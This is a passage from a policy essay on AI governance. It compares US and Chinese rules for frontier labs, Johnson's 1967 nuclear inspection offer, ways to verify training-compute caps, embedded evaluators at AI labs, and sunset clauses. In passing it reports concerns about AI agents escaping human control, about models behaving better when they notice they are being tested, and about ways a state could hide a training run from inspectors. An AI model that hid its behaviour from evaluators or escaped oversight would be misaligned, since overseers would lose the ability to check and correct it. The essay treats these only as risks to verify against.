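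Sceptical states also need to distinguish the interests of American companies from those of the United States. A rule that ruined start-ups but spared the largest labs would hurt competition among American companies without slowing the country's most advanced work. The pace of that work is what matters to other states, whichever company does it.

### What American labs have to do

At the start of December 2026, none of the main American measures capped the size of a training run. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence had the most prominent signatories. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it in late September. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee it all.

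*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Until the steps are codified, a company that broke its commitments would suffer some embarrassment and perhaps nothing else, so a protectionist government would have no reason to refuse such an accord.

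An executive order of 2 June was similarly mild. It asked companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware). An earlier draft had said 90 days. The order set up no licensing, and *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary.

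The state laws are binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier labs to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares it with New York's law, which allows 72 hours for reports, and with Illinois's SB 315, which adds independent audits of compliance. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, and Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Saxena mentions two other California laws on disclosure, one requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and one dealing with watermarks on AI-generated content.

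New York weakened its RAISE Act before finalizing it. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, written in December 2025, described the act as still requiring a yearly independent audit, and the signed text also required labs to test for "unreasonable risk" before deployment. Neither requirement appears among the main ones in National Law Review's guide to the final version. The penalties are also small. A first violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to the fine.

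The law's one stronger element is that large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state can fine them if they don't. If a lab promised in its framework to stop training when a model passed some danger level, New York could hold it to the promise. This is a mild form of tying hands, because the lab decides what to promise and can change the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

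Since October, New York has mostly prepared to enforce the law. It opened a registration portal, and on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit for AI cases. It also launched a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems independently. Governor Kathy Hochul has been considering a further requirement for emergency shut-off mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). That would give the authorities a way to stop a dangerous system, but labs could still train models of any size.

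These laws may also reveal little about Washington, which conducts the country's foreign policy. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) quotes its founding memo, under which federal policy is to "sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance". Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, reports that in March the White House asked Congress to make sure that state laws did not act against the national strategy for AI dominance. A sceptical reader in Beijing would probably conclude that Washington's priority is dominance. Still, Lennett also notes that in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from enforcing their AI laws, so support for some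 domestic rules goes well beyond a few state governments.

The federal government has restrained an American lab at least once. On 12 June, a Commerce Department order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the German broadcaster DW reported. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. The government ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

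This cost Anthropic sales for nearly three weeks, more than the Accord has required of anyone. But the order was meant to keep an American model from foreigners, and it did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. A protectionist state might well accept one company's temporary losses to achieve that.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would make large developers publish information on their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an earlier draft that required audits every six months and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A single continuing violation could cost a lab up to $365 million a year, so labs would have to take these penalties more seriously than New York's fines.

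After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was reportedly rewriting it so that stricter state laws could survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. A duty to disclose this work would not slow it down. A bipartisan bill described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* would go further by letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it judged capable of catastrophic harm.

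None of this had passed by 1 December. Meanwhile, Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill, and that one proposed version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Congress was closer to tightening chip limits on China than to placing any limits on American training runs.

### China's rules for its own labs

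China has gone further than the United States in controlling what its labs may release. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes how Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system that requires models to be registered and tested, backed by technical standards. They also enforce it. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a national campaign in 2025 against unregistered models, among other abuses. In Shanghai alone, platforms had taken more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents offline by June of that year.

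However, this is ambiguous evidence to a country that suspects China of wanting to dominate AI. Sheehan notes that the early rules were meant to control how AI created and spread information. A government that wanted to censor chatbots would register and test them whether or not it feared an AI disaster. He also thinks the rules did not dramatically slow innovation. If so, China has given up little of its position in AI by adopting them.

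The newer rules on loss of control are better evidence, because censorship doesn't require them. A policy of May 2026 tells developers to become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents, and China is drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the concern to an official framework of September 2024, which said that future AI might copy itself and seek power. These rules suggest that Chinese officials believe in the danger. They provide much less evidence about whether China would give up any advantage over weaker countries to reduce it, since safer agents are useful to China too.

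In October 2026, China proposed limits on its labs' exports of 23 AI technologies. A commerce ministry spokesperson said in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* that the purpose is to ensure "the safety and controllability" of the technology. The draft would ban the export of some systems with strong cyberattack abilities and require a licence to export frontier models. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that a model would count as frontier if it met any one of several tests, such as having at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using at least 10²⁶ FLOP in training, or ranking in the top ten on a leaderboard.

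The draft restricts exports but leaves Chinese labs free to train what they like at home, so it resembles the American chip controls more than a shared cap. In his September essay, a month before the draft, Chen Yixin called national security a pretext for such restrictions, according to ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026). A poorer country that relies on Chinese models could now make much the same complaint about Beijing. China has recently used the catalogue it wants to extend mainly to list technologies that give it leverage over other countries, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out.

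The controls may still cost China business abroad. Its labs won users and trust around the world by publishing their models' weights, the internal numbers that let anyone download a model and run it. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released its newest flagship without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their models' cyberattack abilities. If foreign customers leave as a result, China will have given up market share for a safety measure. The size of that loss is hard to predict, because the draft promises automatic licences for open-source exports, and Colville wonders whether these will be more than extra paperwork.

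| Measure | Status at the start of December 2026 | Main duties | Does it limit training or release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Neither |
| California SB 53 | In force | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Neither |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, registration | Neither |
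| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 | Neither |
| Chinese model registration | In force | Registration and testing | Release |
| Chinese policy on agents | Issued in May 2026, compulsory standard in preparation | Safeguards against loss of control | How developers build agents, but not their size |
| Chinese export controls | Draft, with registration of exports already compulsory | Licences, and bans for some systems | Release abroad |

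### One review for American and Chinese models

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a single safety review that every advanced model would have to pass before release. A neutral technical body would write standards covering the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test models against the standards and certify those that passed. The same tests would apply to American and Chinese models, including those with open weights. Cloud companies and model-hosting sites would have to check that foreign open models were certified before offering them. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

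He presents this as the alternative to open protectionism, in which Washington would ban Chinese models and press other countries to boycott them, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. He doubts a boycott would work. After the Commerce Department's order in June, other governments know that American models can become unavailable overnight and won't want to depend on them entirely.

A common review would be a better signal than a boycott, but it would limit the release of models, not their training. An American lab could fail the review and still use the model internally, even to build the next one, so the United States might keep most of its lead. The tests could also restrict Chinese labs more than American ones. Chinese labs publish weights more often, and once users have downloaded a model, they can remove its safeguards. Requiring safeguards that users can't remove would be reasonable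 for safety, but it would mostly stop Chinese releases. Beijing also would not easily accept American certification as neutral, whoever wrote the standards.

Sceptical states would learn more from the review's decisions than from its rules. If reviewers held back a flagship American model for six months and approved a Chinese competitor in the meantime, American companies would lose customers to the rival that a protectionist government would most want to stop. If every American model passed and every Chinese one failed, the cause might be a real difference in safety, but few people in China would believe that unless Chinese experts could repeat the tests.

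Sheehan would start with something less ambitious. He thinks binding agreements between the two countries are probably out of reach for now, and that each should improve safety at home for its own reasons while telling the other what it is doing. He does not expect this to make either side trust the other's intentions. Measures that each country would take anyway can't distinguish a state motivated by safety from a protectionist one, though they can show that a country's officials understand the danger and are working on it. MacCarthy's review could show more, because the United States might have to give something up. But Washington would probably need a new law to offer it credibly, since the June order gives no agency the power to keep an unsafe American model off the domestic market.

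## What would it prove to let outsiders inspect domestic labs?

Even if Congress capped American training runs, a Chinese official would have only Washington's word that the labs were obeying. Foreign inspectors could check for themselves. Letting them in would also make cheating riskier. That should bother a protectionist state more than a safety-motivated one, because the protectionist state would be more tempted to cheat.

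The closest precedent is from 1967, when the United States offered to open its civilian nuclear plants to international inspectors even though the treaty then being negotiated would not have required it.

### Johnson's offer

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading beyond the five countries that had them. Under the draft, all other members would have to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors would visit nuclear plants and check the accounts of uranium and plutonium to make sure nobody was diverting material to bombs. Countries that already had bombs would not have to let inspectors in.

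Japan, West Germany and Italy feared that inspections would hurt their nuclear industries by disrupting plants and exposing trade secrets, while American competitors would have neither problem. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency* describes these fears in a State Department history published with the text of the later agreement. They resemble the suspicion that AI limits are really about keeping a commercial lead.

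A declassified history from the U.S. Department of State records other complaints. Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian diplomat, told American officials that Italy's constitution forbade treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. He also worried that France might escape inspection and draw nuclear investment away from its neighbours. West Germany and Italy belonged to Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, which already ran its own inspections, and they did not want the IAEA to displace it.

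The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, so a treaty that required inspections in every country would have lost one of its two main sponsors. The United States volunteered instead. On 2 December 1967, President Johnson promised to let the IAEA apply its safeguards to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". He said that his country was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Britain made a similar offer two days later.

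The Press' *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967) reported that Johnson's offer covered more than 80 reactors and left out only six, all in military establishments. It also said the offer surprised diplomats. Allied governments had less reason to be surprised, because a West German ambassador had mentioned an Anglo-American safeguards offer at a NATO meeting in September, according to the State Department's history. At the same meeting, Canada said it would reconsider its own objections if the United States and Britain made such an offer publicly.

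Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, called the speech "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls", and the Italian president welcomed it at once. Yet on 6 December West Germany asked NATO for further assurances, including that safeguards be reciprocal and non-discriminatory. Italy still had reservations about every version of the safeguards article under discussion, whereas Japan had told the Americans before the speech that it had no strong objection to any of them. The dispute over the article ended only in January 1968, when the Soviet Union accepted wording that let Euratom negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA.

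It is therefore hard to say how much Johnson's offer achieved. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation calls the American and British offers "instrumental" in winning over the main industrialised countries, but this is the American government judging its own initiative. Von Baeckmann, an IAEA adviser, reached a similar view in *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (1988), citing the declaration West Germany made when it signed the treaty. The offer probably helped with the complaint about commerce, while the new wording dealt with the complaint about Euratom.

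The offer did not persuade India, which never signed the treaty. India's main objection was strategic. When American diplomats pointed to the offer in February 1968, Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's atomic energy commission, still called the treaty discriminatory. He said it would let the nuclear states keep building up their striking power and leave India exposed to China.

### What the inspectors saw

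The American agreement took effect in December 1980, thirteen years after the speech. West Germany and Japan had already ratified the NPT, relying on a promise that no inspector had yet tested.

All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed voluntary offer agreements. Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) explains that the American and British texts follow Johnson's promise in theory, while the other three are narrower. None gives the IAEA rights close to those it has in states without nuclear weapons, where safeguards apply to all nuclear material. The table's last column comes from Hiroshima for Peace, which took it from the IAEA's report for 2019.

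| State | Agreement in force | What the state opened | Facilities under safeguards or holding safeguarded material in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1978 | All civilian activities, with exceptions for national security | An enrichment plant and two stores |
| United States | 1980 | The same | One store |
| France | 1981 | Material that France designates | A fuel plant, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant |
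| Soviet Union, later Russia | 1985 | Plants on a list that Moscow provides | One store |
| China | 1989 | Plants on a list that Beijing provides | A power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant |

The United States first listed more than 200 facilities as eligible for inspection. In 1981 the IAEA chose three for full inspection: two power reactors and a plant that made reactor fuel. For most of the decade, the agency replaced them with others about every two years. Von Baeckmann reports that in 1986 inspectors spent about 900 working days in the four nuclear-weapon states that then had agreements, compared with about 7,400 in the rest of the world.

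By about 2016 the American list had grown to some 300 facilities. According to *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, the IAEA had carried out more than 700 inspections since 1981, but at only about 20 sites, or 7 per cent of the list. Only one site was under full safeguards at the time. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, says the IAEA has not selected any NRC-licensed plant for inspection since 2010.

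Money was the main reason the IAEA did not fully inspect the eligible plants in the United States and Britain. There were as many of them as there were plants in all the states without nuclear weapons, so inspecting them fully would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget. Australia proposed concentrating on plants with advanced designs and those that mattered for international competition. Governments at the time had in mind between a fifth and a third of full inspection, but even that never happened. Inspectors would also have learned little about the spread of nuclear weapons by watching civilian plants in countries that already had such weapons.

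The totals understate how substantial the arrangement was. By the end of 1984, every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors had come under either full inspection or a lighter duty to report and keep records. These were the plants German and Japanese companies competed with. At a new enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, inspectors even had limited unannounced access to the centrifuge halls until the government cancelled the project in 1985.

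### Did the offer reveal anything about motive?

The first test is how much a state with the wrong motive would lose by making the offer. A government that wanted inspections to handicap foreign nuclear companies would have given up some of that advantage by opening its own fuel plants. It would have kept much of it, though, because its companies took turns being inspected while their foreign competitors had inspectors all the time. A government that wanted to keep its lead in nuclear weapons would have lost nothing, because the weapons programme stayed closed to inspectors.

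The offer also passes the second test, because a sincere government would have given up little by making it. The Senate approved the agreement unanimously, so not many senators can have thought it a great sacrifice.

The results on the third test, visibility, were mixed. The IAEA alone decided which of the listed plants to inspect, which made it harder for Washington to show off a few model sites. But Washington wrote the list, and the agreement forbids the IAEA from sharing most of what it learns. Other governments receive little more than a yearly conclusion. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the conclusion for all five nuclear-weapon states covers only material "in selected facilities".

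The offer is weakest on the fourth test because the United States can easily undo it. Washington may remove a plant from the list if the plant takes on work of direct national security significance, and may move nuclear material out of an inspected plant.

So the voluntary offer was weak evidence of American motives, but it seems to have helped. West Germany and Japan probably wanted fairer treatment more than proof of sincerity, and the promise gave them some. Both also depended on American military protection and had other reasons to join. The complaint about equity has not gone away. At a 2013 meeting of the IAEA's board, one member urged the nuclear-weapon states to open more of their enrichment and reprocessing plants to inspection, according to Arms Control Wonk.

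An AI version of Johnson's offer could reveal much more about a state's motives than the original did. Johnson could open civilian plants to inspectors without exposing the source of America's military advantage. In AI, commercial companies build the most capable models, so opening their labs would expose what a protectionist state wants to guard. But, as with a training cap, an exception for national security could make the offer much less revealing. A model that can break into computer networks has military uses, and a government could exempt almost any frontier lab on those grounds. Sceptical states should therefore check what is exempt before they judge the offer.

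### What an AI inspector would have to check

Inspectors need a rule to check. Suppose the United States and China agreed to the common cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training runs. Inspectors would have to confirm that each country had described its declared data centres accurately, that no training run in them exceeded the cap, that the labs had tested their models properly, and that neither country had hidden any large data centres.

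The size of frontier training makes it easier to detect. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might manage 40 per cent of that over a long run, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take 29 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a lab would need about 290,000 chips, which with their cooling would draw roughly 400 megawatts, about as much electricity as 300,000 American homes use. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but a site on this scale would still be hard to hide from satellites, power companies and chip suppliers.

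A cheat willing to wait could hide the same run more easily by using fewer chips. With 29,000 chips it would take 1,000 days, but the site would need only about 40 megawatts and would look like many ordinary data centres. The model might be out of date by the time the run ended. A cap of 10²⁶ would be much harder to police, because 29,000 chips could exceed it in just over three months.

Inspectors at a declared site could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records. They could then look for unaccounted computing power, as the IAEA does for uranium. A site with 200,000 chips provides 73 million chip-days a year. If the lab reported using 20 million for training and 50 million to answer customers' questions, only 3 million would be unaccounted for, too few for a run above the cap, but the lab might have lied about the 50 million.

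In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on racing to build superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are optimistic about inspections. They argue that a state project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, and that inspections have historically worked in such conditions. Today's labs do not fit that description, because they train new models and serve customers with the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings.

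Inspectors could distinguish training from serving customers by how the chips communicate. In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, while a small group of chips can answer a customer's question alone. Inspectors could therefore watch or restrict the connections between groups. This works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by producing huge numbers of answers and learning from the best ones, because much of that work looks just like serving customers.

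Inspectors could also repeat part of the training. The lab saves copies of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, which would expose any later change to the copy. The inspectors then pick an interval at random, rerun that stretch of training from the saved copy, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. Repeating one per cent of a run might be enough to make lying about it risky. This method would not reveal a second run that the lab had never declared, so inspectors would still need to account for the chips.

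Testing the finished model is probably the easiest part, since outside evaluators already do it. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release come too late. By then, a dangerous model may have been in use inside the company for months. A model may also behave better if it notices it is being tested. Apollo, which sells evaluations and so has a financial interest in the matter, says final tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier.

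| What inspectors check | What they could do with existing equipment | What would need new equipment or more research |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Count chips, read electricity meters, make surprise visits | Sensors that report continuously and that both countries trust |
| Training runs | Study records, interview staff, repeat parts of a run | Chips or network monitors that log their work without revealing it |
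| Model evaluations | Run their own tests on the lab's premises | Proof that the lab uses the same model it submitted, and tests that a model can't recognise |
| Undeclared sites | Examine satellite images, power use and chip sales, hear whistleblowers | Reliable ways to locate chips after their sale |

Some current chips can already certify which software they are running, but the manufacturer vouches for the certificate. China would have little reason to trust Nvidia's word about American labs, or the US to trust Huawei's about Chinese ones. Both governments would therefore have to examine the monitoring devices themselves. They could order a large batch from an agreed factory, take some apart at random, and install the rest.

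Undeclared sites would remain the weakest point, as they were under the NPT. In December 1967 an American official, Philip Farley, argued for replacing the compulsory safeguards article, partly because inspectors would see only declared facilities and would miss deliberate secret work. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) notes that the IAEA gained a role in short-notice inspections of suspect sites only through an additional protocol of the late 1990s. An AI agreement that didn't allow such inspections would mostly show that the declared data centres complied with its terms.

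### The price in secrets

Even a sincere state might refuse inspection for fear of espionage, which is a greater danger with AI than with nuclear plants because a model, unlike a reactor, is small enough to carry away. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who copied it would have the product of an enormous training run without paying for the run. A good training method is even easier to steal, since an inspector could remember it.

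Inspections could also make data centres easier to attack, because inspectors might learn where the important machines are and how power reaches them. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state which expected a rival's AI to destroy its nuclear deterrent might attack the rival's data centres before the AI was finished. Von Baeckmann mentions a similar fear about inspections of nuclear plants, that someone could use the information for terrorism or a military attack.

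These losses would hurt either kind of incumbent, but inspection would also stop a protectionist one from cheating. Suppose either state would lose 6 from leaked secrets, the protectionist state would lose another 4 by giving up the chance to cheat, and both would gain 5 from being believed. The safety-motivated state would then lose 6 and the protectionist state 10, so neither would accept inspection. If better precautions cut the loss from leaks to 2, the totals would fall to 2 and 6, and only the safety-motivated state would accept.

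Precautions can also go too far. If the inspectors saw so little that a state would lose 1 from leaks and only 1 more from being unable to cheat, both states would let them in. Similarly, under the nuclear agreements, even a state that cared only about its weapons could safely open its civilian plants. The precautions therefore have to protect secrets while still letting inspectors detect cheating.

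Under the American nuclear agreement of 1977, the IAEA may ask for only the minimum information it needs and must protect commercial secrets. If the United States considers a design especially sensitive, inspectors must study it on American premises and leave it there. AI inspectors could likewise test a model on the lab's own computers, without holding a copy. But the lab would then control the machines, and it might learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them. A sealed computer that both sides had examined would reduce both risks.

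Inspectors from neutral countries would also help somewhat, but a Swiss inspector could still take a bribe or have her laptop hacked. Few people outside the leading companies know enough about frontier training to notice a well-hidden run, and the American and Chinese governments might disagree about which countries are neutral.

The most promising precaution may be to limit what inspectors learn. At a British enrichment plant, inspectors helped develop what von Baeckmann calls a "yes/no" technique, which established whether uranium in the pipes was highly enriched. The equivalent for AI would be a device that reported only whether a training run had stayed under the cap, without revealing the data, the code or the exact size of the model. Both sides would have to trust the device, however, and this is the part of AI inspection that most needs new hardware.

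### Evaluators inside the labs

American companies have begun to admit outsiders, though the companies set the terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started work with "employee-like access".

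Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may object to in public. METR seems to have bargained well, since Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published.

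Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that another evaluator, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will also pay for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they evaluate.

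OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organisations may receive source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which its staff will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

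NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that this was less than Altman had seemed to promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

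The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge. He gives OpenAI some credit because nobody forced it to act. ITPro points instead to political pressure, reporting that California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement over what the state called a loss of control of the company's systems. If the pressure was that strong, a company indifferent to safety might have let in the same evaluators.

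METR's team has deeper access at Anthropic than the IAEA ever had in the United States. It works inside the company every day on the most advanced models, and the IAEA's inspectors visited only a few civilian plants. But the IAEA answers to many governments and could choose any plant on the American list, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and decide how much each may see.

A foreign government would have further reasons for doubt. Evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill for future access may hesitate to embarrass it. They also examine whether the lab's models are dangerous, not whether the United States is using a safety agreement to stay ahead. A Chinese official could believe a truthful METR report that Anthropic manages its risks well and still think that American policy was about dominance.

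Such an official would be most interested in the information that is hardest to get. One common estimate of a run's training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with two trillion parameters would reach a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP after about 83 trillion tokens. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it can't share publicly. METR may be able to see some of these figures, but Beijing would have to trust METR's account of them.

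Embedded evaluators could still help prepare for international inspection. The IAEA used its visits to nuclear-weapon states to train inspectors and test new techniques, and METR's staff are now learning what they can find out inside a frontier lab and which secrets they don't need to see. If Washington wanted other countries to benefit, it could list its largest data centres, let an international body choose which ones to visit, and accept evaluators that American companies had not chosen.

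The state would also have to guarantee foreign inspectors' access by law. Otherwise, an order like the Commerce Department's June 2026 order could shut them out overnight.

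## Do expiry dates and independently set thresholds show good faith?

Inspectors can only check the rule that governments have agreed on. If the incumbent alone decides how long a training cap lasts and how large a run must be before the cap applies, even excellent inspectors may spend years enforcing an unfair limit. The incumbent can give up some of this control by accepting a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless renewed, and by letting an independent body set the threshold.

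An incumbent gives up little when it agrees to an expiry date or an independently set threshold. It loses more later, if other states let the rule lapse or the independent body sets the threshold at an inconvenient level. A protectionist state will therefore readily accept both concessions if the details ensure that neither happens.

### Who decides when a limit ends

A protectionist state wants a limit to last for as long as it holds rivals back. Automatic expiry forces the state to argue for renewal to those rivals after they have had several years to see how the limit affected them. A safety-motivated state also dislikes expiry, because the danger may remain, but since it believes the danger is real, it should expect the evidence to convince others.

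Suppose either kind of state would lose 10 points if a limit lapsed after five years, and would gain 5 points from being believed. The expected loss from accepting a sunset clause is then 10 times the chance that the limit lapses. The chances in the table are invented, but they show how much the expected loss depends on the renewal procedure.

| What happens at the end of the term | Chance of lapse, as the safety-motivated state sees it | Chance of lapse, as the protectionist state sees it | Expected costs | Who accepts the clause |
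|---|---|---|---|---|
| The incumbent decides alone | 0% | 0% | 0 and 0 | Both |
| The limit continues unless a majority votes to end it | 5% | 30% | 0.5 and 3 | Both |
| The limit ends unless a majority renews it after reviewing fresh evidence | 20% | 70% | 2 and 7 | Only the safety-motivated state |
| The limit ends unless every member renews it | 80% | 90% | 8 and 9 | Neither |

An expiry date shows very little good faith if the incumbent can renew the rule by itself. When a rule continues by default, its opponents have to organise a majority to end it, and the incumbent only has to stop them. Having the rule lapse by default shifts the work of organising a majority to the incumbent, and requiring fresh evidence for renewal prevents it from simply repeating its old arguments. Requiring a unanimous vote for renewal goes too far, since any one rival could end the limit or demand concessions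 for its vote.

Lawmakers often let rules renew automatically unless someone objects. The European Union's AI Act, for example, gives the European Commission a five-year power, starting in August 2024, to change certain technical thresholds. That power renews for another five years unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object in time. The American chip controls have no expiry date.

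A protectionist state may also believe that AI is dangerous. It would then expect the evidence to persuade others, so it would accept the same sunset clause that a sincere state would. Sunset clauses are therefore better at exposing a government that exaggerates the danger than one that fears the danger and also wants to profit from it.

The length of the term matters as much as the vote. In the earlier example of a ban on new runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, an entrant growing tenfold a year would have caught the leader in about 3.3 years without the ban, before a five-year term ended. A government that expected AI to give one country lasting dominance by 2030 could sign a limit expiring in 2032 without giving up anything it wanted. A term of a year or two would require it to give up much more, but would also leave little time to get inspections working.

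### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25 years

States without nuclear weapons won a term of this kind in the NPT. The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 had no end date, and Italy was among the countries unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons for ever while five others kept theirs. The final wording, which Firmage (1969) reproduces in *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, required a conference twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force to decide by majority whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it "for an additional fixed period or periods".

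Some governments thought even 25 years was too long. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, Australia's prime minister opposed giving up the nuclear option for that long when he could not know how the region would develop.

The conference had no explicit option to end the treaty, so its members could threaten at most a single short extension. Any member could also leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. But a state that left alone lost the protection of its neighbours' promises, while the 1995 vote let all the members bargain together.

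The approaching deadline seems to have produced concessions. On 11 April 1995, six days before the conference opened, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution noting new declarations by the five nuclear-weapon states. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, describes these as negative security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that lack them. Four of the five had also stopped nuclear testing for the time being. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalled that American officials were "taking a lot of flak" over testing, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2016). But the deadline can't fully explain these concessions, because the Cold War had ended and the two largest arsenals were already shrinking.

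Delegates had three draft decisions to choose from. Mexico proposed an indefinite extension with recommendations attached, and Canada proposed one without them. Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states wanted 25-year periods that would renew automatically unless a majority decided otherwise. Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, report that some governments saw this as much the same as a permanent extension, but with more leverage over the nuclear states.

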